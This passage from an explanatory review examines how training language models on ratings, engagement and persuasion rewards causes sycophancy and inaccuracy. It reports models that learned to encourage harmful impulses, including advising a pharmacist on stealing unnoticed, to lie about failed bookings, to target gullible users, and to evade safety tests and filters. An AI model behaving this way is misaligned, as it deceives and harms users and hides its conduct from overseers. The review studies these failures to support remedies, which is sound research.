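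A high correction rate isn't reassuring on its own. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes an experiment in which four of seven models, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult knowledge questions was 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion. The two studies used different questions, but a model that gives way to almost anyone would produce both results.

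The Arizona experiment took three years, and the models it tested, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by the time it was published. Its findings on how models fail in long conversations are of more lasting use. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a user's final impression depended on when the conversation stopped. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it tended to be sarcastic in ways the researchers could not reliably interpret.

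Whether a challenged model reconsiders its answer or just switches it can depend on whether it works through the problem again. In the arithmetic part of Huang and Zhang's study, one model recalculated when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. Inserting a worked solution into the model's earlier turn could help preserve a wrong answer as well as a right one. A model that has just argued well for a mistake may therefore be harder to correct than one that only stated it.

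### Training a model to yield selectively

Training a model only to resist pushback can look like an improvement on a benchmark of easy questions while making the model harder to correct. Suppose a model abandons 35% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones when challenged. Training on examples of holding firm might reduce these rates to 5% and 10%. On easy questions, where the model starts out 90% accurate, its accuracy after pushback would rise from 64.5% to 86.5%. On harder questions, where it starts out 50% accurate, its accuracy after pushback would fall from 62.5% to 52.5%.

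Direct preference optimisation can in principle teach a model both to defend correct answers and to concede wrong ones, using a different kind of preference pair for each. When the user objects to a correct answer, the better reply explains why it stands, and when the answer is wrong, the better reply accepts the correction. If the data contained only the first kind of pair, the policy could lower the loss by never conceding. With equal numbers of both kinds and similarly worded objections, neither "I stand by that" nor "You're right" predicts the better reply. The policy can then lower the loss only by distinguishing the two cases, which usually means rechecking its answer.

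Whoever assembles these pairs has to know which answers are right, because raters who judge by their own beliefs would mark the wrong answer as better in some pairs, especially when the misconception is common.

Equal numbers of objections to right and wrong answers suit training but not necessarily use, because a real user's objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users dispute one in ten of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Among every 1,000 answers, they dispute 90 right ones and 50 wrong ones. An objection therefore raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 10% to about 36%, which is enough to justify checking the answer again but not conceding. In most tests of sycophancy, experimenters object whether or not the model is right, so their objections don't provide this evidence. Even so, rational caution does not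 seem to fully explain why models concede. *Don't Blame The Preferences* cites work by Atwell and colleagues, who compared models with a Bayesian standard for revising beliefs and concluded that sycophancy goes beyond what the standard justifies.

### When a changed mind is the reward

Raters usually reward persuasion by accident, because they approve of whatever has convinced them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made changing people's minds the goal. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and most then discussed one with a language model instructed to persuade them. The discussions averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

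GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, an increase of 52%. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants, no doubt partly because they had more room to move.

To increase persuasion, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would shift, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This form of best-of-N sampling addresses the problem of assigning credit to individual replies, because the reward model scores each reply by the predicted outcome of the whole conversation. In another condition, the researchers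 trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

The table gives the change in persuasion and in the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points. The accuracy figures come from an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Comparison | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chose the replies of open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
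| Open models imitated persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to fabricate, against told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the smaller of the two open models in this comparison, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. Selecting replies didn't change the models' parameters, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning on the same reward would do.

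Imitation had the opposite effect, making the open models more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. They may have picked up GPT-4o's better command of facts along with its style, since it had held many of the conversations they copied. The reward model could instead respond to each person's latest message, and it had no basis for ranking a true reply above a false one that was expected to be equally persuasive.

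The two versions of GPT-4o differ mainly in their post-training. Comparing them shows that a developer's routine update can shift both persuasion and accuracy by more than a deliberate attempt to increase persuasion did. OpenAI has not made the post-training public, so the comparison can't show whether human preferences caused the fall in accuracy.

### Whether inaccuracy causes persuasion or accompanies it

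If false claims themselves persuade people, training a model to be persuasive will teach it to make them. If they only accompany something else that persuades, a developer could penalise them without making the model much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second possibility. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than any rhetorical technique did. Telling a model to give facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a persuasion gain of about 0.3 points. But models that made more claims also made more mistakes, perhaps because they ran out of true claims to make. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

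The most direct test of whether inaccuracy itself persuades people is the fabrication condition, in which Llama was told to invent information. This raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, slightly more than the reward model did, but did not increase persuasion. The reported p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points for the change in persuasion. If inaccuracy alone had produced the reward model's 2.32-point gain in persuasion, fabrication should have produced a gain well above that range. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

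The number of claims can't explain the whole gain either. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing instructions, not replies, but it suggests that the reward model mostly selected for something else, perhaps claims that answered the particular person's objection.

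Falsehood could still contribute to persuasion. A model instructed to fabricate produces clumsy inventions as well as convincing ones, whereas a reward model trained on belief change selects the convincing ones. The growth of fabrication in Wei and colleagues' simulated courtroom fits this explanation.

The topic probably matters too. In the study by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to stay truthful weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories far more than its arguments against them, probably because there was little honest evidence for the mostly false theories. Political proposals usually have honest arguments on both sides, and a model can add weak or mistaken claims to a case that would have persuaded people anyway. A model that is wrong in a factual disagreement is more like someone defending a conspiracy theory. Inventing evidence should therefore help a model most when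 it is wrong about a fact and least when it is making a true correction.

### A study in which preference optimisation added nothing measurable

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it would follow instructions to persuade. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied identity preference optimisation, a variant of direct preference optimisation, to pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had shifted readers' opinions more than the other.

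They then assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or personalised arguments on ten political questions. GPT-4 or the model at one of its three stages wrote the arguments. Participants gave their position before and after each text.

| Texts | Average shift in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
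| The same, after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Imitation increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with no measurable gain from imitation and a clear gain from their reward model.

Dalmiere and colleagues found no measurable gain from preference optimisation, but they say they would need an equivalence test to claim there was none. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, its true contribution could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to +0.06. The upper end would be nearly four-fifths of what imitation added. In a supplementary analysis that allowed for people's starting attitudes, the preference-optimised model came out well below the imitation-trained one at low and middling starting attitudes, and slightly below it at high ones. That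 is hard to reconcile with two nearly equal averages, so the averages are the safer guide. The researchers didn't preregister the study.

Several features of the design gave preference optimisation little chance to help. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments the model had imitated for ten rounds of training, so they contained little new information. The researchers chose the settings for each stage by having another language model judge whether the output was coherent or gibberish, not whether it was persuasive. That criterion could favour settings that hardly changed the model.

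The difference in format may matter most. Participants read finished texts, whereas the reward model used by Hackenburg and colleagues chose among new replies after each of the person's messages. Learning which of two finished arguments worked better doesn't teach a model how to answer a new objection.

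## Training on user ratings and engagement

A chatbot's users produce feedback at almost no cost to the developer when they press thumbs up or down, ask for a different reply, keep talking, or come back the next day. The developer labels each reply 1 if it drew the desired reaction and 0 if it didn't, then trains a reward model to predict P, the probability of a 1. The loss is −log P for replies labelled 1 and −log(1 − P) for the rest. This loss replaces the Bradley-Terry loss because nobody has compared two answers.

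Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried three kinds of label at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The first label was 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually two. The second was 0 if the user asked the chatbot to try again. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

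Return visits are harder to use as labels because they happen days later and depend on many replies. A developer can instead train on an earlier signal that tends to accompany them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied new users of Meta's chatbot. Users who marked a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

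A label based on conversation length can reward a model for starting an argument, regardless of who is right or who wins. Suppose a reply is labeled 1 if the user sends at least two more messages, and 0 otherwise. If a user asks about church windows, gets the correct explanation, says thanks and leaves, the reply gets a 0. If the model instead claims that glass flows and the user objects twice, the false reply gets a 1.

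### How users differ from paid annotators

Developers can tell annotators to check facts or to put accuracy before charm, but users get no instructions. A user's thumbs up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or just that the conversation ended pleasantly. Users also rarely react. Han and colleagues report that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often at the end of a conversation.

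Without a second answer to the same prompt, it is also harder to tell whether a thumbs down is a reaction to the latest reply, an earlier one, or the topic. To measure part of this loss of information, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in Anthropic's public helpfulness data and kept one answer from each. A reward model trained on the single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred. But those labels came from people who had compared two answers, so the test doesn't show how much is lost when real users rate a single reply.

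Users also have a personal stake in the answer, which could make them resent a correction or value it more. They usually rate the reply within moments, before acting on it. Developers could collect ratings after users have seen the outcome, though this is harder to arrange.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what earns high ratings from annotators in general. When users do the rating, the model can read their messages, and sometimes stored notes about them, so it can learn what earns high ratings from a particular kind of person. Annotators who chat with the model, as the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did, reveal similar information.

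### Longer conversations and more hearts

Irvine and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of four drafts of each reply, a method called best-of-N sampling. In a 30-day trial, they assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows the changes relative to no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
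|---|---|---|
| The conversation would continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. One explanation is that people sometimes keep writing to a chatbot because its replies are unsatisfactory, and the label based on requests for another reply filters out some of those cases. Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which matters little when a chatbot is playing a fictional character. The trial shows that a simple reward model can change how much people use a product, but it does not show how the chatbot behaved when users disagreed with it.

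Han and colleagues went further and trained the policy itself. They built a reward model that predicted hearts and combined it with a safety model and a helpfulness model trained on annotators' choices. They then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
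|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, since hearts were so rare. The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users had often given hearts to farewells, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

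The fall in the helpfulness score suggests that annotators and users wanted somewhat different things. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would choose the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. The researchers did not report whether the replies became less accurate. They found that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Such a reward does not train a model to be correct, but the change users noticed was mostly friendliness, not persuasion.

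One company's reward made conversations longer, while the other's taught the model to end them. "Training for engagement" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which behaviour the developer records.

### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model would learn if some users rated harmful replies highly. A language model played all the users, following prompts that described what they wanted and how they would react. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that none would be repeated during training.

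The training loop imitated a developer who repeatedly releases a model and retrains it on feedback:

1. The current model, initially a safety-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, holds a batch of conversations.
2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest are dropped.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. It does not need pairs of answers to the same prompt.
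5. The updated model starts the next round, until the ratings stop rising.

In each setting, the model learned a different way of pleasing its users.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Apparent success, or no mention of the failure | To lie about the booking, or to steer the user away from it |
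| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics: a user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly conceded, going along with what the user already wanted. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this borrowing and explained how to avoid being noticed.

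The booking setting is different because the user wanted a ticket and the model had failed to get one. Users could not see the tool's error message, so a false report of success received the same rating as a real booking. This is the same problem as the hidden installation failure, with a customer in place of the person reading the log. In other conversations, the model questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for example because of the weather. This persuasion was rewarded because users who no longer want a ticket don't mind not having one.

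The advice setting also rewarded persuasion, but the researchers had arranged for the risky choice to turn out well, which they call unrealistic. In reality, someone who takes up smoking on a chatbot's advice might still rate the chatbot highly that day, because the harm comes much later.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model rarely showed it outside the advice setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. Rewarding conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviour noticeably worse, but the researchers attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

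### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Few real therapy users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others preferred sensible advice. The chatbot's memory contained notes describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

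Some invented numbers show why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If a model gave everyone such replies, its average rating would change by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3, or about −2.9 points, so training would discourage them. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give these replies only to susceptible users, gaining three points with them and losing nothing with the others. The formula for how training reweights answers applies to each prompt separately, so the size of the group doesn't change which reply training favors for its members, only how many examples the model has to learn from.

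In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, the model learned to target them without being told who they were. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the model learned to use it faster than it had learned to use the description of gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, and the model had to judge from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others. The 20% figure would probably be lower if fewer users were susceptible, because the model would lose more by guessing wrong.

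These results depend on how the researchers designed the simulation. They decided what susceptible users would reward, and a language model applied that description far more consistently than people would. They argue that a small share of real users plausibly gives such feedback, and they claim only that the behaviour can arise, not that it is common. Testing this on real people would be expensive, and exposing vulnerable users to such replies would raise ethical problems.

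### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for toxic language and ran two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, which covered quiz answers and feedback about poems and arguments. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

The likely reason is that the tests contain none of the cues that triggered the behaviour, such as notes about a lonely user who wants permission to gamble. Language models judging conversations like those in training could recognise the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but they often missed subtler steering in the other two. This check requires access to the training conversations.

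Attempts to prevent the behaviour could also hide it. When the researchers mixed in safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples, the therapy model's test scores improved but it remained harmful. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this largely stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to persuade users not to book, which was harder for the filter to detect.

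Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked the trained therapy model to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Winning over an audience

A company might also train a model on whether its messages win customers, voters or followers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who compared two messages at a time. El and Zou trained the models to imitate the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

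The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell when a detail was invented. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source. The table gives the results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50%.

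| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures combine results from different models. Large relative increases can also be small in absolute terms. If each rate comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test items, the 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches.

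On the same assumption, only Qwen's increase on social media clearly exceeds chance. Both models became more misleading on the election task, which is suggestive. Llama became less misleading on social media while still winning more often, so gaining approval didn't always require false claims. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inaccuracy often accompanies persuasion but doesn't cause it.

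El and Zou checked one result from simulated customers with real people, who also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The comparison did not test whether the pitches left people with false beliefs about the products.

### Tuning a model to win public votes

Votes on Arena fall between annotation and ordinary user feedback, since voters compare two answers but follow no guidelines. Developers have a commercial reason to please voters because the site uses their votes to produce a widely watched ranking.

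*The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* describes an experiment on how much a developer can gain from Arena's data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. They measured its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on MMLU |
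|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy fell slightly, so a model can become much better at winning comparisons without becoming more accurate. Arena prompts often recur from month to month, so training on similar questions probably explains part of the gain, and the model may also have given clearer or more complete answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned to make wrong answers convincing.

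Developers can also apply best-of-N selection to whole models by testing several private versions on the site and publishing only the best one's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, two versions of one model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097. Nine other models ranked between them. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1052 and 1069, so some of the gain from publishing only the best score is luck.

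In April 2025, a dispute arose because Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that differed from the one it released. Arena's operators, whose statement Willison (2025) reproduces, said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Neither account reports whether the customized version was less accurate. Arena voters also tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model tuned on their votes could learn to concede as well as to write at length.

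### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

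A small change in the reward weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the main one, the correction leads by 0.05 points. If its weight rises to 0.7, the agreeing answer leads by 0.05. Starting from an even split, an optimisation pressure of 10 would produce 38% agreeing answers in the first case and 62% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give the real ones.

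OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy, and OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. The user trial was a poor safeguard because users' approval had helped cause the problem, and the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward.

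OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

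OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This evidence comes from a product used by hundreds of millions of people, a scale no laboratory experiment can match. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects, so the claim that the thumbs ratings contributed rests on the company's own judgment. OpenAI also describes a model that agreed with users too readily, and nothing in its account suggests that the model had become better at arguing them out of correct beliefs.

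### Thumbs up for false beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by Anthropic staff, used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that real users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for cases in which the chatbot could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these than to conversations in general.

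In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and who said, for example, that the chatbot had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, still gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it, gave far fewer. We would expect this if users lower their ratings only for harm they have noticed, because people who have come to believe a falsehood usually don't realize it.

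The study can't show that the false beliefs caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, false beliefs arose most often when the chatbot validated what the user already thought. The next most common cause was that it made unjustifiably precise claims about things nobody could know, such as another person's feelings. It less often invented things outright. Most users built on the chatbot's replies, and few tested them against reality. Real users' ratings thus seem to reward mainly conceding to the user, with some unwarranted confidence. Clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in only 0.048% of conversations, though the researchers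 consider this a lower bound because many people never reveal what they came to believe.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N sampling to select answers with higher reward. This did not change the rate of harmful answers much. The reward model did not favour harmful answers as the users' ratings did, but it did not penalise them either. The AI grader was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

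*Who's in Charge?* warns about the incentives that training reward models on such ratings would create, but it doesn't establish how much weight any company gives those ratings. OpenAI's account mentions the thumbs signal but doesn't give its weight. Han and colleagues published the weights they used, but for experimental models from 2025. It is also unknown whether giving users' ratings more weight makes a model less accurate when it disagrees with users. Han and colleagues' trial came close to testing this, since it varied the weight and recorded real users' reactions, but a full test would also have required fact-checking each version's replies.

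## Ways to make correctness pay

In the approval equation, each additional point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points, where t is how often raters approve correct answers and f is how often they approve wrong ones. A remedy has to widen this difference and keep it wide as the policy changes. Debiasing and recalibrating reward models, training on a balanced mix of firmness and concession, and instructing models to stay truthful each partly do this. Other remedies change when people rate answers, which ratings count, what the reward measures, or whether anyone argues against the model.

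### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how well it will work, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after the outcome. Real outcomes take time and bad advice can hurt real people, so they simulated the outcomes:

1. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who cannot see the product details.
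2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, works out the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the shopper needed.
4. A simulated rater who knows the results compares two such conversations, and ordinary preference training follows.

The chatbot's claims do not affect the third step. An inaccurate world model may get the television's resolution wrong, but it would make the same mistake whatever the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

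The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. When the raters judged right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value to the shopper fell. One chatbot learned to say that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers set the value at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $600, buying a suitable one for $800 would score 0.75.

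They then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Value to the shopper | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

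A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The hindsight version also did better on a separate test of made-up facts, averaging 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the other version and 0.44 for the untrained model. The differences on sycophancy were much smaller.

Hindsight lowers f, the rate at which raters approve wrong answers. If seeing the outcome leads raters to reject a share h of the wrong answers they would have approved, the rate falls to f × (1 − h). With t, the approval rate for correct answers, at 0.80, f at 0.65 and h at 0.6, f falls to 0.26, and each additional point of accuracy raises approval by 0.54 points instead of 0.15.

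For many disagreements, though, h is close to zero. Someone who leaves a conversation believing that glass flows will probably never suffer for it. Real users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. Simulating the outcome doesn't help if the world model contains the same misconception. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so their ratings could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues add that a single simulated outcome may be too simple when consequences unfold over many stages.

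### Giving raters a critique

A developer can also help raters find errors by showing them a critique written by another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues, in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critic models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, which could cancel out the improvement.

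The main danger is that raters stop judging and follow the assistant. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a verdict with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. If that happens, the policy is rewarded for any wrong answer the assistant endorses, and the human rating adds no information beyond the assistant's verdict.

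People often defer to a model's suggestions. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's suggestions on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. They adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the suggestions raised their accuracy over working alone by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but did not significantly raise it on the others.

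*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who checked facts with and without an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters with no help. Showing raters two outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this effect. Developers who want independent human judgments therefore have reason to show raters the evidence without the verdict, or a case for each side.

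Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps when the judge is a weaker language model. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the comparison condition, the model that gave the answer also argued for it, unopposed. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. A single critique produced almost all the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

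In the other two pairings, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often when it had a critique to read. The judge summarised the critique when it should have verified it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that before relying on a critic, a developer should check whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge still checks answers itself.

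### Changing the raters or the weight of their ratings

People who write their own prompts may reward agreement more than outsiders do, though this is unproven. If they do, a developer could have outsiders rate the answers, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture would produce less sycophantic models. But a confident false answer can still persuade an outsider who has no opinion on the question, so independent rating would do much more to discourage models from giving in to users' mistaken views than from persuading raters of false claims.

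Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and reweighting the data so that cases where the user is wrong have more influence on training. They have not tested either. As an invented example of reweighting, suppose 90% of the comparisons concern valid claims, where the answer that agrees with the user wins 65% of the time, and 10% concern false claims, where it wins 45% of the time. Agreement then wins 63% of the time overall, and a reward model that cannot tell the two groups apart learns a bonus of 0.53 points for it. If both groups have equal weight, agreement wins 55% of the time and the bonus falls to 0.20. The false claims would need three-quarters of the weight to remove the bonus.

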